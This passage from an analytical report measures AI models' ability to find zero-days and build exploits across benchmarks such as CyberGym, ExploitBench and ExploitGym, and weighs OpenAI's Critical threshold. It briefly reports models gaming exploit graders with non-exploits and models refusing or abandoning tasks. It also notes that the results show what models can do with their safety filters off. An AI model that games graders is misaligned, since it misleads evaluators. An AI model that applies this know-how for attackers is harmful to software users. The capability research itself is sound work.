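The four flaws that both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found give a rough idea of how many the two models missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch. If the second catch contains 4 of the 7 marked fish, it probably contains about four-sevenths of all the fish in the lake.

GPT-5 found 4 of GPT-4.1's 7 flaws and 22 flaws overall. If it found four-sevenths of everything there was to find, the total is:

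N = (7 × 22) / 4 ≈ 38

The two models together found 25, which would leave about 13 undiscovered. But with a sample of only seven flaws, GPT-5's true rate of finding such flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%, so the total could be anywhere from just over 25 to 120.

The estimate is also probably too low, because it assumes that a flaw GPT-4.1 found was no easier for GPT-5 than any other. In practice, both models find the easy flaws, and this makes the overlap large. The invented figures below produce exactly the pattern that Wang and colleagues observed, but with 100 flaws to find instead of 38:

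| | Flaws present | Found by GPT-4.1 | Found by GPT-5 | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 6 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Hard flaws | 80 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100 | 7 | 22 | 4.0 |

The overlap is evidence about the easy flaws, which the two models have nearly exhausted, but it is almost no evidence about the hard ones. Both models also used the same agent software on the same programs, which would have made them more likely to look in the same places.

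Any such estimate covers only flaws that models of that generation could trigger. Carlini and colleagues regularly run Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and grade each run's worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases and the next level in about 100, while Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at those two levels. These figures count crashes, not distinct flaws, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate of 38. But if two 2025 models had found half of the flaws they could trigger, a model released in April 2026 would have been able to find many more than the remaining half.

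### How long a zero-day stays useful

If one model can find a flaw, another may soon find it too. An attacker who keeps a zero-day for later therefore risks a defender finding it and the maintainers releasing a patch, which would make it much less useful.

How often this happens depends on which model each side uses. GPT-5 found 57% of the flaws that GPT-4.1 found, but GPT-4.1 found only 18% of the flaws that GPT-5 found. An attacker using GPT-4.1, the weaker model, would have lost most of its zero-days to a defender using GPT-5, the stronger one. An attacker using GPT-5 against a defender using GPT-4.1 would have kept 18 of its 22. That is an argument for giving defenders early access to the strongest models, as Anthropic did when it first released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers.

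Human researchers seem to duplicate each other's work much less often. The standard reference, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held. About 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile became public within a year because someone else discovered them. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years after its initial discovery.

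CyberGym's 57% and RAND's 5.7% measure different things, so they don't show that AI makes rediscovery ten times as common. RAND's figure is a rate per year, while CyberGym's comes from two searches of the same programs with the same tools. Two human experts who both spent a month on the same small library might also find many of the same flaws. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if someone made it public, so it missed any that other governments or criminals had found and kept secret. All of RAND's flaws also came with exploits, whereas most of CyberGym's only crash a program, and others are probably more likely to overlook flaws that take skill to find and exploit.

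Still, the comparison points to a real change in how searches happen. A human expert who chooses OpenBSD isn't looking at FFmpeg that month, and much of RAND's low rate may reflect how few people were looking at any one piece of code. AI searches cost little enough that many groups can cover the same popular software. If each search has a chance *r* of finding a given flaw, and the searches are independent, the chance that the flaw escapes *k* of them is:

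P(still unfound) = (1 − r)^k

About 45% of flaws would survive four searches if *r* were 18%, but only about 3% would if *r* were 57%. Real flaws would last longer on average, because the searches would keep finding the same easy ones and missing the hard ones. A stockpile would therefore lose its easy flaws quickly but keep hard ones, possibly for years.

A second discovery ends a zero-day's life only if the finder reports it, the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. This process can be slow. Mythos Preview found thousands of potential flaws, with fewer than 1% fully patched. For months, an attacker with a similar model could have used many flaws that Anthropic already knew about. This will probably lead attackers to use zero-days sooner instead of storing them, since waiting risks losing them and using them early still works.

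### Hardened targets and GPT-6 Astra

Later searches in 2026 targeted better-protected software. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The most relevant test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber, which gives the model a security goal to achieve in off-the-shelf software or hardware. The testers don't plant a flaw or tell the model how to reach the goal.

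Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. It solved 63% of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The higher rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that people aren't very good at predicting what a model will find difficult. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

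The 86 successes can't all be counted as zero-days, because a model could also pass by exploiting a known flaw. But Astra did find several zero-days. One affected a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, though the test ran without the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

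These flaws are in software that attackers care about, so each is worth more than most of CyberGym's. There is still no figure for the number of flaws found per dollar. The closest is Irregular's estimate that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That estimate covers all of Irregular's tests, many of which don't involve finding new flaws.

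OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds an internal test with 22 challenges based on language runtimes, file parsers and network proxies like those OpenAI uses. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI says these programs are only a first layer of defence, so the result is better evidence about ordinary components than about hardened systems.

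OpenAI's own experts also supervised longer searches of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). The experts could monitor safety and check results but could not offer ideas or steer the search.

In the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts then determined that the build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used them to gain full privileges from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

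A 41-hour search with 64 subagents could involve over 2,600 hours of model work, so the elapsed time is a poor guide to cost. An attacker with a small budget might not be able to repeat the search.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

These searches were part of the evidence for a decision under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each one requires. Critical is the highest level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

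OpenAI applies the level below, High, to models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or that can substantially help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first Critical condition differs mainly in requiring a model to develop exploits of every severity, in many systems, with nobody guiding it.

Some of the evidence in *Path to Astra* doesn't bear directly on that condition. Its first example is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where the model has to exploit a known flaw and gets the flaw's description and patch as hints. OpenAI also suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a version from 20 newer flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These finds are better evidence that it can discover flaws, but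 they were accidental and don't show how often it would succeed.

The browser and kernel searches match the condition much more closely, since Astra had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. The evidence for "many" is weak, however, because OpenAI describes successes against only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Irregular found zero-days in a wider range of products but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The results may differ because Irregular chose other targets or allowed less computing time, but neither company has published enough to tell.

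On a literal reading, the public evidence falls somewhat short of the first condition, but OpenAI's decision is still easy to defend. A few weeks earlier, it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A browser and a kernel are among the hardest targets, so a model that can break both without guidance can probably break many easier systems that also count as critical. Waiting for a long list of broken systems before adding safeguards would defeat the purpose of a threshold.

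A threshold defined this way still doesn't measure the supply of zero-days. A model could meet it by finding a handful of exploits at enormous expense, while a cheaper model that found hundreds of moderate flaws in ordinary business software might not.

### Zero-days in real attacks

If AI had greatly increased attackers' supply of zero-days, more of them would probably appear in attacks. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The total had also stayed between 60 and 100 for the previous four years, and they see signs that it is levelling off.

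These figures end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show the effect of the strongest models. They also include only detected attacks. Even a large rise in supply might take time to appear in them, because an attacker with a working exploit for a target has little reason to use a second.

The count shows which software attackers consider worth the effort. Microsoft products accounted for 25 of the 90 flaws in 2025, Google's for 11 and Apple's for eight, according to SANS, a security training organization. Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and VMware each had more than one. Much of this software is closed source, while CyberGym's campaign covered only open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but they don't say how many or what it cost to find them.

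Investigators often can't tell who used a zero-day, let alone how the attacker found it. Google attributed only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025 to a particular kind of attacker, and 18 of those 42 definitely or probably to commercial surveillance vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in setting it up probably interfered. Google told the tool's developers,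 who released a patch.

The press accounts are less clear about whether AI also found the flaw. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that the group used language models to find it, while SiliconANGLE describes AI's role in building the exploit. The flaw was a logic error in which the code relied on something it should have checked. Fuzzers are bad at finding such errors, so AI discovery is plausible. One case, in which the attack was bungled, is weak evidence of how many zero-days criminals can now produce.

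Attackers can also learn of flaws that defenders find with AI, as happened with Copy Fail. If maintainers fix the thousands of flaws that Anthropic says it has found, each patch will remove a possible zero-day, but users who install updates late will face many more n-days.

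## From a crash to a working exploit

Whether an attacker starts from a patch, an earlier flaw or only the software, the search ends with an input that triggers a flaw and usually crashes the program. The crash proves only that the flaw can be reached. To steal data or take over a machine, the attacker still has to turn the flaw into an exploit.

Models can be much better at causing a crash than at turning it into a working exploit. In Anthropic's tests on Windows patches, Mythos Preview made 18 PoCs but only 8 exploits, and Opus 4.8 made 15 PoCs but no exploits. Errata Security objected that Brumley's 2008 work stopped well short of a working attack, and the same objection applies to AI tests that count crashes. Brumley has since co-written *ExploitBench*, which also grades the steps after the crash.

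### What an attacker needs beyond a crash

An attacker needs control over what the program does. *ExploitBench* splits the work of gaining that control into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The model first has to run the code that the patch changed, and then trigger the flaw. Next it has to gain limited control of memory inside the V8 sandbox, a defence that confines a faulty script to the memory holding the web page's own objects. It then has to control memory outside the sandbox and finally run code of its choice.

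The test uses 41 patched flaws in V8. The model gets the patch and a short description but no crashing input, and it has three attempts at each flaw. The table shows on how many flaws each model reached each stage in at least one attempt.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
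| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview did about one and a half times as well as Opus 4.7 when measured by crashes alone, but at the last stage Mythos Preview scored 18 and Opus 4.7 scored 0. These results date from spring 2026, before OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's perfect score.

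An exploit also has to be reliable. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that an attacker may get only one try. The *ExploitBench* grader therefore runs each submission three times, changing the random values and memory layout, and gives credit only if it works every time. The public exploits for one flaw depended on luck, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, Brumley's co-author, had once discussed its approach with the author of a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

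Finally, a working exploit often needs more than one flaw. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking control of a single browser tab. The attacker usually needs at least one more flaw to escape the browser's separate process sandbox.

### Why many tests stop at the crash

Wang, Schiller and colleagues published *ExploitGym*, a successor to CyberGym with the same lead author, in May 2026. It starts where CyberGym stops, and they compare it with 11 earlier security benchmarks for AI agents. Seven contain no exploitation tasks, and the other four have at most 200 tasks each.

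Crashes are much easier to grade than exploits. A sanitizer detects crashes automatically, but it also stops the program at the first memory error, before an exploit can do anything. *ExploitGym* therefore had to rebuild its programs without sanitizers and find another way to recognize success. It also has no known exploit for many of its tasks, so a failed attempt may mean that the flaw can't be exploited. With a crash benchmark, testers can confirm beforehand that a crashing input exists.

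Models also find ways to satisfy a grader without completing the task. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had to strengthen their checking program several times because Claude kept passing it with results that weren't exploits. Cost is another obstacle. An *ExploitBench* attempt with Mythos Preview cost about a hundred times as much as a CyberGym task with GPT-4.1, though part of the difference is due to the model's price.

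### ExploitGym's results

*ExploitGym* has 898 tasks built from real, patched flaws: 520 in userspace programs (software that runs outside the operating system's kernel), 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't receive the patch.

To succeed, the model has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to read a randomly generated secret. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the supplied flaw. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. The team then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on.

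| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Total including other flaws | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
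| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The success rates of the three strongest models don't show that V8 is substantially harder to exploit than userspace software, although Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe it that way. Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in each group. The kernel was harder, with Mythos Preview exploiting 6% of its flaws and GPT-5.5 exploiting 11%. Other processes constantly change the kernel's memory, many of its flaws depend on timing, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

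The choice between target-only grading and counting any flaw matters here too. GPT-5.5 read the secret in 210 tasks but used the supplied flaw in only 120 of them. In the rest, it usually found a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it abandoned the supplied one as hopeless and searched elsewhere. All 210 successes would be useful to an attacker targeting that version of the software. Counting them all reduces Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 37 tasks to 16. The extra successes aren't necessarily zero-days, because old software often contains other flaws that somebody has already reported.

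The lead is also uncertain for other reasons. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview attempts itself and gave the model an extra instruction file, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic also used only Claude as the judge. When the *ExploitGym* team compared its judges with human experts on 58 successful attempts, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. If Claude made mistakes at that rate throughout, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high, which isn't enough to change the ranking.

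More time helped the best model, Mythos Preview, a great deal. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, it had 127 successes after two hours and 204 by the end, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. In the main run, Mythos Preview had 157 successes in two hours, 30 more than in this one, so the total from any one run is only a rough guide.

Some scores are low because models stopped early or refused the task. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after classifying a flaw as unexploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. The main results come from research access with the companies' safety filters off. When the team switched OpenAI's filters back on and used its default prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task. The table therefore shows what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model, or after getting past the filters.

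### The Firefox 147 comparison

Anthropic's best-known evidence about exploits comes from the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues reported that the model had succeeded twice in about 350 attempts to exploit these flaws. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits by Mythos Preview.

These numbers count successful attempts, not distinct flaws. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the testers sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran five attempts from each, or 250 in all. The model could switch to a different crash, and part of the task was to choose a promising one. Almost every successful attempt ended up using the same two flaws.

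The testers also ran a version without those two. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8% of the 250 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%, so the newer model's success rate was about 90 times as high. That ratio shows how much more reliable it had become, which matters to someone who needs a single way into a particular browser. The fourfold difference in flaws exploited is more relevant to estimating how many other browser flaws it could exploit, but four flaws are a very small sample.

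Removing the two best flaws improved the score of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had identified the two as promising but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it worked on flaws it could exploit.

The test has little room left to measure progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 245 successes in 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. A model could in principle score 100% by exploiting one flaw over and over, so this score doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 can exploit nearly every flaw in the set.

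### How PoC and exploit scores diverge

On CyberGym, which requires only a crash, Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only those scores would expect a moderate improvement and miss the jump from 2 exploits to 181.

A newer Anthropic test measures how well a model finds flaws and how well it exploits them in the same runs. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and an entry point for fuzzing, but no hints about any flaw. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. The three models tested were almost equal at finding flaws but differed widely at the highest level of exploitation, which is controlling what the program does next.

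| Model | Runs that reached at least a crash | Runs that took control of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

Luck could explain the difference between 17 and 13, but probably not the difference between 17 and 4. Anthropic chose about 830 entry points for which it already had crashing inputs, so the 79% isn't an estimate of how many programs contain flaws.

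Epoch AI, an outside research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

### What a supplied crash reveals about each route

A crashing input is an extreme hint, since it shows where the flaw is and how to trigger it. But an attacker who has just found a zero-day without help also holds one, as does an attacker who has found a variant. A single scale of hint levels from zero-days to n-days would therefore be misleading, because it would put *ExploitGym* at the far n-day end. *ExploitGym* measures P(exploit | triggered), the last factor in the chain for every route, so its result is relevant to n-day, variant and zero-day risk.

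The other information testers supply can still make a test fit one route better than another. An n-day attacker would have the patch, which *ExploitGym* withholds by default, so its standard setting is closer to the position of someone who has just found a zero-day. The Firefox crashes came from an unguided search of the then-current browser, so that test continues a zero-day search from where it stopped. *ExploitBench* supplies the patch and withholds the crash, so the model has to trigger the bug as well as exploit it, as an n-day attacker must.

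Cheng and colleagues also report a test of the whole chain on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model had to find a flaw in each of 12 contracts and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight tries each, taking a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. Real attackers had already exploited every contract, so the test simulated a zero-day search.

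An exploitation rate measured for one route doesn't transfer directly to another, because the flaws differ. Most of the zero-days found in CyberGym's unguided search were of types that rarely give an attacker control. In Anthropic's newer test, Mythos 5.1 took control of the program in roughly one of every 38 runs that reached a crash, whereas the older Mythos Preview exploited about one in five of *ExploitGym*'s userspace flaws. The kind of flaw that an unguided search finds probably explains part of this gap, though the tests also differ in set-up and grading. A better estimate for zero-days would start from crashes found in such a search.

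### Tests with the defences switched off

The testers behind these results made the targets easier to attack. *ExploitGym*'s main experiment switched off defences that real systems use, and the Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox. Restoring the defences in *ExploitGym* cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and left four of the seven models with no successes.

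That drop exaggerates the effect of the defences somewhat, because a second attempt can fail by chance. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three attempts on a flaw it could exploit. If the same held in *ExploitGym*, repeating its 157 successful tasks with the defences still off would have given about 105 successes. The 45 successes with the defences on would then be 43% of the expected number, instead of 29% of the original 157.

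*ExploitBench* answers the objection more directly. It ran V8 with all its normal defences on, and Mythos Preview still exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. In *ExploitGym*, the same model exploited only 17 of 185 V8 flaws with defences on. *ExploitBench* supplied the patch and allowed three attempts. Its flaws came from a list maintained for exploit research, while many of *ExploitGym*'s came from fuzzing and may not be exploitable.

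Both benchmarks run V8 outside the browser, so neither shows that a model can take over a computer through a web page. OpenAI's supervised search, in which GPT-6 Astra escaped a browser's sandbox, is stronger evidence that a model can.

Tests with weaker defences are still useful as an early warning. Opus 4.6 scored zero in *ExploitGym* with the defences on, the same as GLM-5.1, but succeeded 15 times with them off. Its two Firefox exploits in March had already led Ben Asher and colleagues to warn that models were getting closer to complete browser attacks.

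## Whether a score at one hint level predicts another

Hinted reproduction costs much less than the other tests. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full CyberGym run at about $3,000 for a model that doesn't reason at length, and software grades the answers. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone cost nearly $20,000, and people still had to check the findings. If models that scored higher at one hint level also scored higher at the others, testers could use the cheapest test to judge n-day, variant and zero-day risk.

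### The case for a single test

Scores at different hint levels are probably somewhat related. To trigger a flaw from a description, a model has to follow data through a program and build an input that reaches the faulty code. It needs the same skill to confirm a flaw it found by itself.

Wang and colleagues go further and call CyberGym "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". They cite GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 both in reproducing vulnerabilities (22.0% to 9.4%) and in searching for zero-days in current software.

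Comparing two models can't establish whether a score at one hint level predicts a score at another. Even if the two abilities were unrelated, the same model would score higher on both tests half of the time. With *n* models, the chance of getting the same ranking on both tests by luck is 1/*n*!, which is 50% for two models, 17% for three and 4% for four. Meeting the usual 5% standard therefore takes at least four models, even when the rankings match perfectly.

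GPT-5's reproduction score also depended heavily on its reasoning setting. On a sample of 300 tasks, it reproduced 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. The first score is slightly below GPT-4.1's, and the second is more than twice as high as GPT-4.1's. The zero-day search used only the high setting. If reproduction reliably predicts zero-day discovery, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning should find fewer zero-days than GPT-4.1, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

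Scores from successive Claude models support the claim better. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym* lists level 1 scores of 28.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50.6% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6. In CyberGym-E2E's unguided search, the same three models found and repaired a flaw in 10.6%, 19.2% and 37.9% of tasks. The two sets of scores rise together, but newer models from one company tend to improve at almost everything, so their scores on two unrelated tests would probably do so too. The agreement is much weaker among models of similar age from different companies, which are a harder test of the claim.

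### GPT-4.1 at all four levels

Wang and colleagues ran only one model, GPT-4.1, at every CyberGym level:

| Level | What the model gets besides the old code | Target flaws triggered | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.5% | 53 |
| 1 | A description | 9.4% | 142 |
| 2 | A description and a crash trace | 13.1% | 197 |
| 3 | All of that, the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% | 258 |

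Results for GPT-4.1 alone can't show whether a ranking of models would hold from one hint level to another. Even with the patch, the trace and the repaired code, GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the flaws, so most of its difficulty lay in building the input. At level 1, it reproduced 43.5% of the flaws whose original PoC was shorter than 10 bytes, but no more than 6.4% in any group whose PoCs were 100 bytes or longer. A model that was good at building inputs but bad at searching would gain far more from the hints.

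GPT-4.1's 3.5% score at level 0 understates how often it could find a flaw, because only the target flaw counts. The instructions make this worse by telling the agent to "stop when you trigger the crash", so an agent that crashes the program through another flaw stops there and fails the task.

In CyberGym-E2E, models found and repaired some flaw 2.1 to 4.5 times as often as their repair also fixed the target flaw. If the same ratio held for GPT-4.1, it would have found some flaw in roughly 7% to 16% of the level 0 tasks, which is close to its 9.4% at level 1. Part of the description's apparent benefit may therefore come from specifying which flaw counts rather than from helping the model find one. This is only a guess, because GPT-4.1 is weaker than the models behind that ratio.

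### Earlier tests with and without a description

The best-known comparison, which predates CyberGym, is the 2024 paper *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Richard Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description and one (7%) when it didn't. On those numbers, a score with hints would be almost useless for predicting how well a model searches without them.

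Some of the same researchers later worked on CVE-Bench, where AutoGPT did better without the description than with it because the grading was looser. Both tests compared runs with and without a description, so the effect of removing a hint evidently depends on the flaws and the grading.

Scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same thing across benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 93% on CVE-Bench, 83.6% on CyberGym and 25% on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit, or 35% with six hours. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without giving the model the vulnerability description or the source code, according to Epoch AI, while ExploitGym supplies an input that already triggers the flaw. If the 93% comes from OpenAI's usual set-up, the model scored highest with the weakest hint and lowest with the strongest. The model's goal and the software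 it targets affect the score more than the hint does.

BountyBench, which Zhang and colleagues built from 40 bug bounties worth between $10 and $30,485, tests agents on different tasks in the same software. In the first results, Codex CLI and Claude Code were almost equal at repairing flaws, at 90% and 87.5%, but they exploited 32.5% and 57.5% of the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues' own agents exploited between 40% and 67.5% but repaired only 45% to 60%. Repair scores alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about which agents were best at exploiting flaws.

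*AgentCyberRange* (2026) applies graded hints to websites and networks. For a website, the model first gets only the address, then a list of the vulnerable pages, and finally the type of flaw on each page. Running several models at every hint level would show directly whether their ranking changes as they get more hints.

### CyberGym-E2E's two settings

The largest comparison comes from CyberGym-E2E, which Shi and colleagues built from 920 flaws in 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only setting, the model gets a crashing input and its crash log and only has to repair the flaw. In the end-to-end setting, it has to find, trigger and repair a flaw without either.

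Each attempt had limits of 90 minutes and $10, except in the row without a spending limit. The first five rows come from an initial set of 615 tasks and the others from all 920.

| Model and agent | Patch-only | End-to-end: triggered any flaw | End-to-end: triggered and repaired it | End-to-end: repair also fixed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
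| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 68.9% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
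| Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Models with similar patch-only scores can differ widely in the end-to-end setting. Under the $10 limit, the three newest models scored within about four points of each other in the patch-only setting, but in the end-to-end setting they found and repaired a flaw in 37.9% to 65.9% of tasks.

In the first five rows, the patch-only and end-to-end scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.04 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). GPT-5.2-Codex came last in the patch-only setting and second in the end-to-end one. Five set-ups are too few for a precise estimate, and two of them use the same model. The spending limit also cut off more than half of Opus 4.5's runs.

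The patch-only task is also defensive. Repairing a flaw from a crash log is different from what an n-day attacker does, so these results don't directly test whether level 1 scores predict zero-day discovery. They do show that scores can diverge even when the flaws, the agent software and the limits are the same.

Grading only on the target flaw would also have hidden a difference between models. GPT-5.4's rate of repairing at least one flaw per task was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its rate of fixing the target was only 1.7 points higher. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.6 fixed more targets than GPT-5.4 but repaired slightly fewer flaws overall.

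A tester also cannot calculate the end-to-end score by multiplying the scores for the separate abilities. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the flaws it had triggered itself, but only 87% of those the testers supplied. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show gaps of similar size. These models seem to find flaws they understand well, so a test on flaws chosen by someone else underestimates how well they handle their own. Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code showed the opposite pattern, repairing 59% of the flaws it found and 77% of the supplied ones, perhaps because searching had used up much of its budget.

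Even at the same hint level, a score at one budget doesn't reliably predict the score at another. With $5 per task, Gemini 3 Pro found and repaired a flaw in 17.4% of tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex in 14.5% and Opus 4.5 in 11.0%. But without a spending limit, Opus 4.5 scored higher than either of the other two models did with $10 per task. Its success rate rose again, to 41.2%, when Shi and colleagues gave it a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, along with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed.

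The end-to-end setting gives the model some guidance, because the prompt says that the code contains a vulnerability and suggests memory errors to look for. The paper's account of typical successful runs begins with the model reading a description of the vulnerability, but the published prompt has no such description. That passage may refer to an earlier version of the test. If some models did get descriptions, the end-to-end scores would be too high.

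### How level 1 ran out of room

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best combinations of model and agent solved about 20% of the level 1 tasks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview solved 83.1%, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists the company's own system first on the August 2026 leaderboard with 97%, ahead of Sangfor's at 93.2% and Microsoft's at 91.0%.

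Most of the recent gains came from the software around the models. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, barely more than Mythos Preview had scored in April. Tencent (2026) reports 84.0% for its multi-agent system using GLM-5.1, whereas Zhipu AI had reported 68.7% for the same model using Claude Code. TrendAI's system relies mainly on Opus 4.6, which scored 67% by itself. A later correction, which Epoch AI adopted, raised that score to 74%.

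Much of TrendAI's 97% score might not carry over to other software. TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds, and the system stores the outcome of each attempt to guide later ones. About 30% of its solutions used no language model. A fuzzer found many of these within a minute or two, starting from inputs that had triggered related flaws. The system holds more than 15,500 such inputs from over 180 projects. CyberGym has 188 projects, so the collection probably includes answers to other CyberGym tasks. An attacker with a similar collection would have an advantage against those projects, but less of one against software that nobody had fuzzed before.

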